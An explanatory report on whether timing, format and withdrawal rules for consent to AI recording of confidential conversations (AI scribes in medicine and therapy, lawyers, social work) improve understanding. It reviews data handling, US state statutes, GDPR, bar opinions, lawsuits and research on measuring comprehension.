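# Consent to AI recording of confidential conversations: do timing, format and withdrawal rules improve understanding?

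## What happens when AI records a confidential conversation?

Doctors, therapists, lawyers and social workers have long kept notes of what people tell them in confidence. Many now use software that records the conversation, transcribes it and summarises it as a first draft of those notes. AI capture means recording a conversation and having AI transcribe, summarise or otherwise process it. In medicine the usual tool is an AI scribe, also called ambient documentation, which runs in the background of a consultation and drafts the professional's note. Legislators have begun to write rules on when and how professionals must ask permission before they switch on such a tool. Judging whether those rules help people understand what they agree to requires knowing what happens to the data, which passes through more steps than most patients would guess.

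### From the microphone to the record

In NPR's *I'm a human doctor with human intelligence* (2026), Mara Gordon, a family doctor in New Jersey, describes asking whether the patient is comfortable with the AI recording tool, starting an app on a personal smartphone and setting the phone on the desk. Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026) observed much the same routine in English clinics and hospitals for *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, although some clinicians there paused the recording between patients instead of ending it, then asked the next patient and switched it back on.

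The microphone picks up everyone in the room. When relatives attend, Gordon's app has to separate three or more voices. Clinicians in a University of Pennsylvania pilot confirmed consent with everyone present before recording (Duggan, Gervase and colleagues, 2025, *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*). A clinician can also pause the recording during a sensitive part of the conversation, an option UC Davis Health offers patients on its *Clinical Note-Taking Technology* page. If nobody stops it, the nurses' version of Microsoft's scribe, Dragon Copilot, keeps recording for up to 120 minutes, according to Microsoft's *Dragon Copilot experience for nurses FAQs*.

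The audio then goes to the vendor's servers, and Gordon's phone keeps no copy. In the United States those servers must meet the standards of HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. The vendor is probably a "business associate" under HIPAA, a contractor with its own duty to protect patient data, as Gerke and Simon (2025) explain in *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies' Influences*. How long the audio is kept varies. UC Davis Health and UCSF Health, two Californian hospital systems, delete recordings within about 30 days, while Microsoft keeps audio and transcripts for up to 90. Commure's *Data retention policy* sets six years for audio, transcripts and notes. When a clinician deletes a session, it disappears from the clinician's account, but an encrypted copy remains available to authorised staff for legal and audit purposes. NHS England's guidance, *Using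 AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, allows clinics to delete the recording and transcript as soon as the professional has signed off the summary, unless they need them to monitor the tool. Patients cannot tell from anything in the room how long their recording will be kept.

The professional may not know how long the audio is kept either. In its FAQ for nurses, Microsoft says in one answer that audio files "aren't retained after processing" and in another that they are retained for up to 90 days. The first answer may concern only playback, but a nurse who had read only that answer would misinform a patient in good faith.

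Speech-recognition software turns the audio into a transcript with the speakers labelled. In early versions of these tools, Gerke and Simon note, the recording, transcript and note typically went to an outside company for human review, a step that newer versions skip. With Microsoft's product for nurses, only the nurse who made the recording can open the transcript within the hospital, and only during the same shift. Selected Microsoft employees may also open recordings or transcripts to resolve support tickets or to check clinical accuracy while improving the AI models. Microsoft suggests that nurses tell patients that nobody but the nurse is listening "in real time", which is accurate but leaves out the people who might listen later. Patients in the UK have a legal right to a copy of the audio and transcript while these exist, and NHS England tells organisations to pause deletion once a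 request arrives.

Next, a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, turns the transcript into a draft note. In the Pennsylvania pilot this usually took less than a minute. Because the model interprets the conversation as well as transcribing it, it can omit a detail, attribute a remark to the wrong person or invent something. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a review, distinguishes this risk from the errors of ordinary dictation. When one of Gordon's patients, who had metastatic cancer, did not accept the diagnosis, the draft note stated that the patient had been misdiagnosed.

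NHS England makes the clinician accountable for checking every draft and removing information about other people that does not belong in the record. With a stand-alone tool, the clinician then copies the text into the record by hand. One clinician in the Pennsylvania pilot reported spending at least as much time on corrections as on writing notes without the tool. Eileen Kim, a physician at the University of California San Diego, told Gordon that overburdened doctors lack the time to review everything properly, and that other AI tools may then draw on the faulty notes and spread the errors.

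Once the professional files the note, other staff can read it, and it is kept as long as the rest of the health record. A promise to delete the recording quickly tends to hide a trade-off. Deletion protects the patient's privacy, but, as Gerke and Simon point out, it can also leave a doctor who must rely on memory unable to spot a mistake.

Secondary use means any use of a recording or transcript beyond the service itself, such as improving the vendor's product. Microsoft says de-identified data from Dragon Copilot can be used to build and evaluate AI models, but it is less clear how thoroughly the company removes identifying information. Its FAQ for nurses limits model training to anonymised data, while *Frequently asked questions about Dragon Copilot* describes the data as "deidentified or pseudonymized". The difference matters because in pseudonymised data a code replaces the patient's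 name, and anyone with the key can trace it back. UCSF Health rules out secondary use for research and training altogether. CPCMG, a medical group that uses the scribe Abridge, reports that any research or development uses de-identified data unless the patient explicitly consents to more. HIPAA does not apply to properly de-identified data, but Gerke and Simon warn that others can often re-identify people by combining datasets. Voice recordings are especially hard to de-identify because software may have to alter the voice itself. It is also hard to say how much of this data a patient can later withdraw.

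### Other rooms, other kinds of confidence

AI recording works in technically the same way in therapy, legal advice and social work, but the basis for confidentiality differs. Therapists have a professional duty of secrecy, and in many places the law also keeps what clients say from being used in court, on the theory that people will not speak openly otherwise. Legal advice is protected by privilege, which belongs to the client and can be lost if the client gives outsiders access to the conversation. Social workers also have a duty of confidentiality, but they may have to pass on what they learn to protect a child, and their files contain a lot of information about relatives and neighbours who were not at the meeting.

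Therapy patients may be told little about what happens to recordings of their sessions. The health system Kaiser Permanente introduced an AI scribe in 2024 that records entire mental health sessions, according to LAist, a Los Angeles news outlet. Providers told LAist that they must obtain consent first, but that the consent process does not cover where the recordings are stored, for how long, or who has access to them.

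### How common the tools are, and what clinicians gain

AI scribes have spread fast. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed a national survey in which 73% of hospitals reported using ambient documentation in 2025. A hospital counts as a user even if only a few of its doctors have the tool, so the share of conversations recorded is certainly lower. In a survey of 3,151 US physicians by the professional network Doximity, 29% named voice-based documentation or ambient scribes as a use of AI (HIT Consultant, 2026). In Australia, two in five general practitioners use AI scribes, according to a Guardian report of March 2026 cited in Digital Rights Watch's *Off the record*.

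The gains for clinicians look real but smaller than the early pilots suggested. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 physicians to Microsoft's scribe, a rival called Nabla, or usual practice. Physicians with Nabla spent 9.5% less time on notes than the control group, while those with Microsoft's tool showed no significant change. In the Pennsylvania pilot, which had no control group, note time had fallen from 10.3 to 8.2 minutes per appointment with the same Microsoft product. Both scribe groups in the trial reported less exhaustion and a lighter task load, and both noticed clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally". The physicians used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, which may have diluted any effect on time. A second randomised trial, by Afshar and colleagues, followed 66 practitioners over 24 weeks and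 found less work exhaustion and about 20 minutes less documentation a day, according to the review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*. The pooled estimate in the meta-analysis *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* favoured a saving in documentation time, but its uncertainty range included no saving.

### A decision and a signature

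Informed consent has four elements. Disclosure is the professional's explanation of what will happen, the risks and the alternatives. Comprehension is what the person can then correctly say or recognise about the arrangement, as shown by a test and not by their own report that they understood. Voluntary choice means that nobody pressures or manipulates the person into an answer. Authorisation is the act of giving permission by signing, saying yes or ticking a box.

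Some elements of consent can be present when another is missing, as an invented case in Gerke and Simon's article shows. A patient called XY wants to ask a new doctor about cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms but does not want audio evidence of the question. XY reads the consent form, which says that refusing will not interfere with care, and declines the recording. On the day, the medical assistant remarks that "most patients consent", and the doctor explains that the tool now does the documentation. XY feels awkward and gives in. Asked later about any other concerns, XY says no. The clinic disclosed some information, XY evidently understood the part that mattered most, and XY authorised the recording, but the choice was not voluntary. An auditor who looked only for a recorded yes would miss this.

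Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp's classic analysis of this gap, *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), separates two meanings of informed consent. In autonomous authorisation, a person intentionally permits a professional to go ahead, with substantial understanding and without being controlled by others. Effective consent is whatever satisfies the rules of an institution or legal system, typically a signature on the right form. A patient can sign a valid form without understanding it, and a mature fifteen-year-old can understand and decide but lack the legal power to consent. Rules about how and when to ask directly govern effective consent, but researchers have to test people to find out whether those rules also produce autonomous authorisation.

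Even in law, signed consent does not cover every use of a recording. Gerke and Simon cite the American case of a chiropractor whose patients had signed forms that allowed recording for medical purposes. He used the recordings to coach colleagues in selling long courses of treatment, and a court convicted him under the federal wiretapping law.

### Why this is unlike consent to surgery

Most thinking about informed consent developed around surgery and other treatments, and some of it fits AI recording badly. Gerke and Simon argue that the American legal doctrine of informed consent probably does not apply to AI scribes, since it typically covers a "medical or surgical procedure" or treatment and a note-taking tool is neither. Other laws, such as those on wiretapping, may still require permission, and Gerke and Simon consider the doctor's ethical duty to disclose broader than the legal one.

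Patients are asked about recording at every appointment, whereas they decide about an operation once and usually treat that decision as significant. Someone with a chronic illness may hear the request to record dozens of times. They may learn more about recording over time, but they may also stop listening. Under NHS England's guidance, clinicians must for now inform people at the start of each session, though spoken notice may become unnecessary for those who already know the technology.

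The risks also differ from those of surgery. A surgeon can name the likely complications, often with a rate for each, and the patient will usually know if one occurs. A recording can cause harm if it leaks, if a specialist reads a wrong sentence in the notes three years later, or if someone uses it in a way the patient never imagined. Each of these is unlikely for any one visit and hard to trace afterwards, and nobody can give the patient a reliable probability.

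A recording can also capture private information about people who have not consented to it. A patient may describe a sister's drinking or a husband's temper. The clinician can leave these details out of the note, but they will already be in the audio and the transcript.

Finally, an operation is meant to benefit the person who consents to it, whereas the trials of AI scribes measured mainly what the tools do for clinicians. Patients may well benefit indirectly. Gordon values being able to make eye contact, and a less exhausted doctor probably gives better care. But the review *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* cites a study at several US hospitals in which clinicians who adopted scribes had about half an extra visit per week, and Gordon worries that health systems will press doctors to fill the saved time with more patients. This matters for consent because the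 person asking for it has a stake in the patient's answer.

### Time before and time after

Lawmakers can protect the decision whether to consent in several ways. A timing requirement sets when the professional must ask for consent, for example "in advance" or "at least 24 hours before". A format requirement sets how the professional must ask, for example in writing or in a separate document. Revocability is the right to withdraw consent after giving it.

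Two stronger safeguards come from other areas of law. A waiting period is a compulsory gap between receiving information or giving consent and the act itself. A cooling-off period is a limited time after an agreement in which a person can cancel without penalty, as with some doorstep sales. A waiting period delays the recording, but by the time a cooling-off period begins, the conversation may already be stored on a server and a note based on it may be in the file.

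All of these rules add friction, meaning the time, effort or awkwardness of a consent step, for both patients and professionals. The question is whether they also improve understanding of AI recording. Few researchers have tested the rules on AI recording itself. Many more have studied consent to operations and medical research, online privacy notices, and laws that impose a wait or allow a change of mind. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from those fields, where the decisions only partly resemble this one.

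## What do current rules require?

In the United States, rules on consent to AI recording come mostly from the states, and the newer ones focus on therapy. Several legislatures have drawn on Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, which bars AI from acting as a therapist but lets human therapists use it for support tasks. If the AI records or transcribes a session, the client must first receive written notice and give written consent. Colorado and Maine enacted their own versions in 2026. Two Florida bills with a stricter timing rule died in committee, and California's governor vetoed a bill that both chambers had passed almost unanimously.

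| Measure | Status | Timing | Format | Revocability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, HB 1806 | In force since August 2025 | Before recording, no fixed gap | Written notice; specific written consent, not buried in general terms | Client can revoke |
| Colorado, HB 26-1195 | Approved June 2026 | Written notice "in advance"; one consent lasts until the use materially changes | As in Illinois | Client can revoke; therapist cannot deny therapy for refusing or revoking |
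| Maine, LD 2082 | In force since July 2026 | Before recording | Written notice that also covers data handling; consent | Client can revoke (bill as introduced) |
| Florida, SB 344 and HB 281 | Died March 2026 | At least 24 hours before services | Written, informed consent | No provision |
| California, SB 903 | Vetoed September 2026 | Before recording | Written or spoken, with documentation (April version) | Client can revoke; refusing costs no right to care (April version) |
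| California, AB 1979 | Signed September 2026 | No provision | No provision | No provision |

### How far ahead the request must come

The Illinois Act does not set how long before the session a client must sign, so a client who reads the form in the waiting room can consent as validly as one who took it home for a week. The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Restrictions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Relating to Psychotherapy Services* comes a little closer to a timing requirement by saying that the client must receive the written notice "in advance". The Act does not define the phrase, and it applies only to the notice, not to the consent. A careful therapist will email the notice with the appointment confirmation, but one who hands it over at the door can argue that this is also in advance.

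The Florida Senate's *SB 344* (2026) and the Florida House of Representatives' *HB 281* (2026) would have let therapists record or transcribe a session only with written, informed consent given "at least 24 hours before the provision of services". Neither bill got past its first committee. The Florida Senate's tracker shows that SB 344 died in the Health Policy committee and HB 281 in a House subcommittee, both on March 13, 2026.

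The wording could mean 24 hours before each recorded session or 24 hours before therapy begins, in which case one signature might cover years of recordings. Either way, a therapist could not have recorded a new client who needed a same-day appointment, but could still have seen that client and taken notes by hand. The wait would therefore have delayed the recording but not the care, unlike the waiting periods in abortion and divorce law, which supply most of the evidence on whether waits help. A bill introduced in the Mississippi Legislature in 2026 also used 24 hours, but counted them back from the session. As of September 2026, Mississippi had enacted no AI-specific rules, according to *AI in Health Care* (2026), a survey of three southern states by the law firm Phelps Dunbar.

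States also have to decide how often the therapist must ask. In Colorado a single consent covers every later session unless the purpose or manner of use "materially changes". Clients therefore aren't asked repeatedly, as patients in English clinics are, but the Act doesn't define a material change. A new vendor, a longer retention period or a contract clause that allows model training would each alter what the client had agreed to. The therapist may not notice such a change, because the vendor's terms can change while the app looks the same.

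### What counts as a yes

Illinois defines consent as a clear, explicit affirmative act that communicates a freely given, informed, voluntary and specific agreement in writing, which can be electronic. Accepting broad terms of use that mention AI among unrelated matters does not count, and neither does hovering over, muting, pausing or closing digital content, or an agreement obtained by deception. Much of this wording also appears in consumer privacy law, where it deals with cookie banners and sign-up screens. The hovering rule is irrelevant in a therapist's office, but under the rule against broad terms, a clinic does not obtain consent by adding a line about AI to its general intake form.

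Colorado kept these exclusions but left "freely given", "informed" and "voluntary" out of its definition. Other parts of its Act partly make up for this. The notice requirement supplies information, and the ban on denying therapy protects the freedom to refuse.

In both states, the notice needs to state only that the therapist will use AI and for what specific purpose. One sentence explaining that the therapist will use AI software to draft session notes would probably satisfy both statutes. The client would still not learn about the points on which products differ most, such as how long the vendor keeps the audio and whether it uses the data to improve its models.

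The Maine Legislature's *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), as introduced in January, would have required therapists to explain how they store and keep session data, how the data is used in AI training and how it is deleted after therapy ends. The governor signed an amended version on April 13, according to the Maine Legislature. The law firm Orrick summarises the enacted duty more loosely, as giving written notice of the AI's use and purposes and information on data collection and processing.

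Neither the Illinois Act nor Colorado's requires therapists to check whether clients have understood the notice, and Florida's bills would not have required it either. An inspector can check a file for a notice and a signature, but these laws do not require any record of whether the client understood.

By contrast, the April 2026 version of California's SB 903 let therapists inform clients and obtain their consent orally or in writing, as long as they documented it (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, *Bill Analysis*, 2026). The bill also covered triage and screening, which often happen by telephone, where it is awkward to get a signature. Spoken consent is quicker, but the only evidence of it is usually a note by the person who asked.

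### Refusing and withdrawing

Consent under the Illinois Act must be revocable, but the Act has no procedure for revoking it and no rule on existing recordings. It also does not expressly protect clients who refuse. If a therapist turns away a client for refusing, the client could argue that any consent given under threat of being turned away would not have been "freely given", but that argument is of little use to someone who refused and still needs a therapist.

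Colorado's ban on denying therapy covers clients who refuse consent at the start and those who revoke it later. Because it applies only to denial of therapy, it may not cover lesser disadvantages, such as a longer wait for a therapist who works without the tool. California's April bill had a similar clause, under which clients who declined kept all their rights to care.

Illinois can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation, while Colorado treats a breach as a violation of its licensing law for mental health professionals. Regulators will often depend on clients noticing that something went wrong. The California board had received a few complaints about AI in therapy over the previous year, including one from a person who had declined AI-written notes and said the therapist used AI to write them anyway. The board expected SB 903 to bring about 150 more complaints a year.

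### AI laws without a consent rule

The governor vetoed SB 903 on September 30, 2026. The bill had passed the Assembly 74 to 1 and the Senate 40 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). The final text still would have required notice and consent before AI could record a session, according to the official digest reproduced on CalMatters' *SB 903* (2026) page. The April version would have forbidden companies to train AI models on any psychotherapy data, but the final version would have forbidden this only where it was inconsistent with other law.

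AB 1979, which became law in California at the same time, aims instead to protect professional judgment. The California Nurses Association sponsored it, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). Clinics and hospitals must take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed staff can still exercise independent judgment when a clinical decision support system informs a patient's care. The digest on CalMatters' page for the bill lists no duty to ask before recording, and it describes an exemption for automated documentation "that does not involve the application of professional judgment". A scribe that drafts notes is probably exempt, although one could argue that deciding what to leave out of a note takes some judgment.

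Vermont's legislature dropped a consent rule before passing its final bill. The Vermont General Assembly's *H.816* (2026), as the House passed it, covered physicians and defined consent as a written, voluntary, informed and revocable agreement. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), which the governor signed on June 17, still covers physicians but has no consent clause. It lets professionals use AI tools that comply with HIPAA if they review and approve the services. An advisory council must report by January 15, 2027 on how the state should regulate AI use by mental health professionals, so legislators may consider a consent requirement again.

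### Where only general law applies

These statutes don't cover most conversations. A family doctor in Denver, a lawyer in Chicago and a social worker on a child-protection visit are not providing psychotherapy, so whether they must ask for consent depends on older law.

The oldest of these rules are the laws on recording conversations. Federal law and most states follow a one-party rule, which lets people record a conversation they take part in without telling the others, so the clinician's own consent is enough. An all-party rule requires consent from everyone in the conversation. Becker's Hospital Review's *Ambient AI lawsuit highlights importance of patient consent* (2026) counts 11 all-party states. Florida is one of them, so therapists there still may not record in secret, even though its two bills failed. Phelps Dunbar advises Florida practices to get consent from everyone the tool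 will record, including relatives and staff, and to offer another way of taking notes to anyone who declines.

These laws set strict rules on who must agree to a recording but require little about what those people must know. A patient who hears "I'd like to record this for my notes" and nods has probably consented, even without learning that a company will process the audio. Good practice goes somewhat further. The *Ambient Listening AI Scribe Consent Guide* (2026) from CTRC, a telehealth centre in California (an all-party consent state), gives physicians a script for asking, replies to patients who agree or decline, and a model sentence for the chart stating that the patient gave verbal consent before the visit started.

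HIPAA adds little on consent. It lets providers use and share patient information without permission for treatment, payment and "health care operations", the administrative work of running a practice. If a clinic treats AI documentation as operations, it needs a contract with the vendor but no agreement from the patient. HIPAA gives extra protection to psychotherapy notes, but only if the therapist keeps them apart from the rest of the record, so a transcript in the ordinary file would not qualify. The law firm McDermott warns in *All about AI scribes* that clinicians who put off finishing a note risk making the recording or transcript part of the patient's official record by default. A patient who agreed to a temporary recording could then end up with a permanent one without being asked again.

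New York is a one-party consent state, and CHCANYS's *Ambient Research Summary* (2025), written for the state's community health centres, concludes that providers do not have to obtain patient consent but may be wise to tell patients. It also mentions clinics that post a notice in the waiting room. Among the association's model forms of July 2026, *Patient Disclosure to the Use of Ambient Intelligence Tools* (2026) informs patients about the tool, while a companion form asks clinicians for their informed consent because the tool will record their voices.

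404 Media's *Mayo Clinic is Using AI to Listen to Emergency Room Visits* reports that Mayo Clinic uses AI to record conversations between patients and nurses, including in emergency rooms, unless the patient opts out. At least some patients probably do not know about the recording, and they cannot opt out unless the hospital makes them aware of it.

### The lawsuits

Patients have begun to test the recording laws in court. In November 2025 Jose Saucedo brought a proposed class action against Sharp HealthCare, a hospital system in San Diego. Saucedo alleges that a clinician used Abridge to record an appointment without asking, and that the visit note included a statement that the patient had agreed. The claims, which rest on California's all-party recording law and its medical confidentiality act, are allegations, not court findings. If they are true, a standard sentence like the one in the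 CTRC guide can appear in a chart even when nobody asked the patient, so its presence does not prove consent.

Proposed class actions over AI recording also name Allegheny Health Network in Pennsylvania and Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio, and the same caution applies to their allegations. Pennsylvania has an all-party law, so recording without the patient's consent may be enough for a claim. Ohio has a one-party law, under which the clinician's own consent is normally enough, so a patient there needs some other legal ground. Federal law offers one, because its one-party rule does not protect people who record in order to commit a crime or a civil wrong. A court convicted the chiropractor who coached colleagues with recordings of patients under that federal law.

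### The UK and the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK kept in its own version after leaving the EU, requires an organisation to have a legal basis for using personal data. Consent is only one of six. Health data also need a further justification, such as the provision of health care. A public hospital usually relies on its public task as the legal basis and the provision of health care as the further justification, so it doesn't need the patient's consent to process the recording.

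One reason not to rely on consent is that a patient may not feel free to refuse. The recitals to the GDPR, which explain its aims, treat consent as unreliable where there is a "clear imbalance" between the person and the organisation, especially a public authority. Someone who depends on the local clinic is in roughly that position. When the organisation doesn't rely on consent, the patient gets information about the processing and a right to object, but the organisation can override the objection if it shows compelling grounds.

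In England, clinicians also owe patients a common-law duty of confidentiality. For ordinary care they rely on implied consent, the assumption that patients expect the people treating them to use what they say. NHS England requires clinicians to tell people about the tool at the start of each session, which helps make that assumption fair. Patients would not expect what they say to be used to develop a vendor's product, and that use generally needs explicit consent or a separate legal approval.

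Under the GDPR, an organisation that chooses consent as its legal basis must keep the request separate from other matters and make consent as easy to withdraw as to give. The requirement for a separate request mostly does not apply to a public hospital's note-taking, but national law can still require permission. In Germany, for example, recording another person's private speech without authority is a crime, so a doctor needs the patient's permission whatever the legal basis under the GDPR.

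### Lawyers

Professional rules for lawyers require more explanation than any of the therapy statutes. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, informed consent means that the client agrees after the lawyer has adequately explained the material risks and the reasonable alternatives. Under the association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), lawyers need a client's informed consent before they put confidential information into a generative AI tool that learns from what users enter, because the information might later be disclosed to someone else. A boilerplate clause in the engagement letter is not enough, and the Illinois legislature reached the same conclusion for therapists a year later.

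The New York City Bar Association's Formal Opinion 2025-6 tells lawyers to obtain a client's consent before using AI to record, transcribe or summarise a conversation. This is stricter than New York state law, which would let the lawyer record without asking. However, bar opinions are mostly advisory, and they leave the timing to the lawyer. Besides the risk to privacy, storing a transcript on a vendor's server gives an opponent one more place to try to obtain it, and the client may have to fight over whether privilege still protects it.

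### The Illinois exception for physicians

The Illinois Act covers professionals from psychologists to music therapists, and any other professional the state authorises to provide therapy, "except for a physician". A psychiatric nurse must therefore get written consent before using an AI scribe in a therapy session, but a psychiatrist doing the same work does not have to.

Travis Gilly of the Real Safety AI Foundation criticizes this exclusion in *Except for a Physician*, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Gilly on Consent to Clinical Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Gilly argues that the exclusion was deliberate, since the legislature had just written a careful standard and then exempted the profession most patients see. In Gilly's view, other laws don't fill the gap. HIPAA doesn't require consent once a clinic classifies the recording as operations, and the same classification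 exempts the recording from Illinois's biometric privacy law. The state's eavesdropping law does require agreement, but once the doctor has disclosed the recording, courts can treat a patient who keeps talking as having consented. Judges developed this concept of implied consent in cases about people in custody, and Gilly thinks it fits a consulting room badly.

Gilly's point about ordinary doctors applies more widely, because family doctors take psychiatric histories, hear about anxiety and adjust psychiatric drugs, so a great deal of mental health care happens outside the Act. Gilly cites evidence that far fewer patients consent once they learn where the audio goes and who has a commercial interest in it. Gilly argues that a vague request therefore imposes a burden on patients with a stigmatised diagnosis when they see a doctor, and bases a disability-discrimination claim on this. It is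 uncertain whether a court would accept that claim.

The article also proposes five disclosure questions for judging consent rules and applies them to Illinois, Texas and California. None of the three states' rules covers all five, so even the clients whom the Illinois Act protects may not learn everything Gilly thinks they need. Texas does worst on format, because it has approved for its public hospitals the kind of boilerplate line that Illinois defines as not being consent.

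There is a practical argument for exempting physicians. KevinMD's *Illinois new AI therapy ban has a loophole* (2025), a critical commentary on a physicians' website, traces the exemption to the written-consent rule for AI scribes and reports that the state medical society apparently objected to being included. The Act defines therapy broadly, as services to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioural health. If it covered physicians, a routine appointment about blood pressure could become therapy as soon as the patient mentioned panic attacks, with the recording already running. Cautious clinics would then ask every patient for a signature, and few people would read a form they had to sign at every clinic.

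That argument works for family doctors but hardly at all for psychiatrists, who know before the appointment that the conversation will be about mental health. Maine's bill, as introduced, covered psychiatrists but no other physicians. The Illinois Act also seems to have been drafted in haste. It reserves therapy for "licensed professionals", a term that excludes physicians, so read literally, it bars psychiatrists from offering psychotherapy in Illinois. Courts are unlikely to read it that way, but the wording is slight evidence against Gilly's view that the legislature knew exactly what it was leaving out.

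## How can understanding be told apart from a signature?

A signature shows that someone authorised a recording. Finding out whether they understood it requires asking them questions, and the result depends heavily on how the questions are asked. Most of this testing happens in medical research, where volunteers must give informed consent before joining a trial, and researchers there have not agreed on a method. Faisal, Wade and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and evaluating participant understanding of consent processes in clinical trials*, reviewed 148 studies. To measure understanding, some researchers had tested knowledge, others had tested memory, and some had asked people how satisfied they were. Only three of the tools had high-quality evidence behind them, and the most popular tool was not one of them.

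### Recognition, recall and teach-back

In a recognition test, people pick out the right answer, for example by judging whether the statement "the company keeps your recording for 90 days" is true or false. In a recall test, they answer an open question, such as "What happens to the recording after today?", in their own words. Recognition tests are quick to score, but guessing inflates the results. A person who knows nothing will, on average, get a third of the answers right when each question offers three choices, according to the trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials, and half of them right on true-or-false questions.

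MacQueen, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Comparison of Closed-Ended, Open-Ended, and Perceived Informed Consent Comprehension Measures*, compared true-or-false and open-ended tests of understanding on 80 women in Mwanza, Tanzania. A research assistant read each woman the same consent form, 4,705 words long in English, for an invented trial of a daily pill to prevent HIV. Half the women, chosen at random, then judged 39 statements true or false and got an average of 32.4 right. The other half answered open questions covering the same 39 points and mentioned an average of 23.8.

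Guessing could explain most of that gap. A woman who knew 26 of the points and guessed at the other 13 would score about 32.5 on the true-or-false test. But the open questions probably missed some knowledge. One question and a few prompts covered eight separate benefits of taking part, and the women named 3.6 of them, while the other group recognised 6.6. Some may have known more than they thought to mention, or felt shy about saying it. The true level of understanding is probably between the two scores.

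The choice of test can also change which topics look difficult. In the pilot study *A mixed-methods assessment of understanding (AoU) tool for AIDS vaccine trials*, 35 adults in southern Africa answered closed and open questions about four ideas from a hypothetical trial. Their scores for the risk of a false positive test were the highest of the four on closed questions (0.84 out of 1) and the lowest on open ones (0.4). A clinic that relied on true-or-false questions could therefore focus its explanations on the wrong topic.

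People can remember a fact without seeing what follows from it. In *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research*, people answered about 90% of the factual questions about a study correctly, but only about 35% correctly answered the one question that required an inference. That is only one question, and it may have been an awkward one, but AI recording raises many of this kind. A patient may remember that the vendor uses "de-identified data" to improve its product without realising that the data would include the conversation they are about to have.

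Teach-back means asking people to explain in their own words what they have heard, then correcting any mistakes. The correction changes their understanding, so a researcher who wants to measure it has to record the first answer before correcting it. In a clinic, the purpose is the correction, which helps most if it comes before the person decides. Faisal and colleagues found only 12 studies that tested people before they consented. Around a third of the studies they reviewed tested volunteers after consent, when the volunteers had already acted on any mistake.

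People also forget. A delayed retest repeats the questions later, and 37 of the 148 studies included one, usually after one to four weeks or two to six months. In *Informed choice about breast cancer prevention*, a randomised trial, 54% of the women who saw an online guide to two drugs that lower the risk of breast cancer counted as having made an informed choice straight afterwards. Three months later only 18% did, mainly because their knowledge had faded. Forgetting doesn't make the original decision uninformed, but it matters for AI recording, where one agreement can cover years, as it can under Colorado's therapy law. A client who no longer remembers agreeing is unlikely to think of revoking it.

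### Feeling informed and being informed

Asking people whether they understood would be much simpler than testing them. The Quality of Informed Consent questionnaire (QuIC) is useful here because it does both. The first part uses 20 questions to score knowledge from 0 to 100. In the second, people rate their own understanding on 14 items, and those ratings are converted to the same scale. Steven Joffe and colleagues (2001) developed the questionnaire and sent it to 287 patients who had just joined cancer trials at three linked institutions in Boston, and 207 replied.

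The median patient's self-rating of understanding was 89, and 90% were satisfied with the consent process. The average knowledge score was 78, but 74% did not recognise that their trial involved non-standard treatment, and 70% did not recognise that the treatment was unproven. Yet 202 of 204 knew they could have refused to take part. Patients' self-ratings correlated only weakly with their knowledge scores, at 0.25 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. Ratings of each patient's understanding by the staff who had obtained consent were no more accurate, correlating with the knowledge scores at 0.23.

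Some of the wrong answers may not have been mistakes. To be marked correct, patients had to disagree that all the treatments in their trial were standard. Of 29 patients receiving the standard treatment in a randomised trial, 18 agreed, probably because they were thinking of their own care. The researchers also gave the questionnaire to the staff, and only 46% of those who replied chose the "correct" answer that trials exist mainly to help future patients. Anyone who writes a comprehension test has to decide which answers are right, and professionals may disagree.

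The Tanzanian women were confident too. Whichever test they had taken, they rated the explanation as easy to understand on about 34 of the 39 points, more than they got right on either test. MacQueen and colleagues concluded that asking people whether they understood or have any questions is not enough. If a clinician explains an AI scribe and the patient has no questions, that is weak evidence that the patient understood.

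### Whether the decision fits the person

Someone can pass a comprehension test and still end up with a decision they did not want. XY, the invented patient who declined recording on the form and gave in at the appointment, understood it well enough. Marteau, Dormandy and Michie (2001) devised a measure of informed choice that would identify this problem. The measure was built for health screening and records whether people have good knowledge of the test, whether their attitude to it is positive or negative, and whether they take it. A choice counts as informed only if knowledge is good and the decision matches the attitude, so declining can be as informed as accepting. XY's choice would not count because the decision and the attitude conflict. A patient who welcomes the AI scribe but does not know where the audio goes would not meet the knowledge requirement.

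On this measure, most people can accept a test while very few make an informed choice. In *Attitude, knowledge and informed choice towards prenatal screening for Down Syndrome*, about 80% of 275 women accepted the test. The researchers set aside 56 women with neutral attitudes and counted only 31 of the other 219 (14.2%) as having made an informed choice. That figure may be unreliable, because exactly 31 of the 219 also acted against their own attitude. The match may be a coincidence or a mix-up of two counts.

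The measure also depends on what researchers mean by "good" knowledge. Some set the pass mark at the median score in their sample, so about half the people count as knowledgeable however little anyone knows. Others fix it in advance. *Informed choice and routinization of the second-trimester anomaly scan*, a Dutch study, required correct answers to four of six true-or-false statements. Someone who guessed at all six would pass about a third of the time, although the women could also answer "I do not know". *Common methods of measuring 'informed choice' in screening participation* (Ghanouni, Renzi and colleagues, 2016) describes a study with 13 knowledge questions in which the researchers tried every pass mark from 8 to 13. The share of people who had made an "informed choice" fell from 88% to 19% as the pass mark rose, although their answers were the same.

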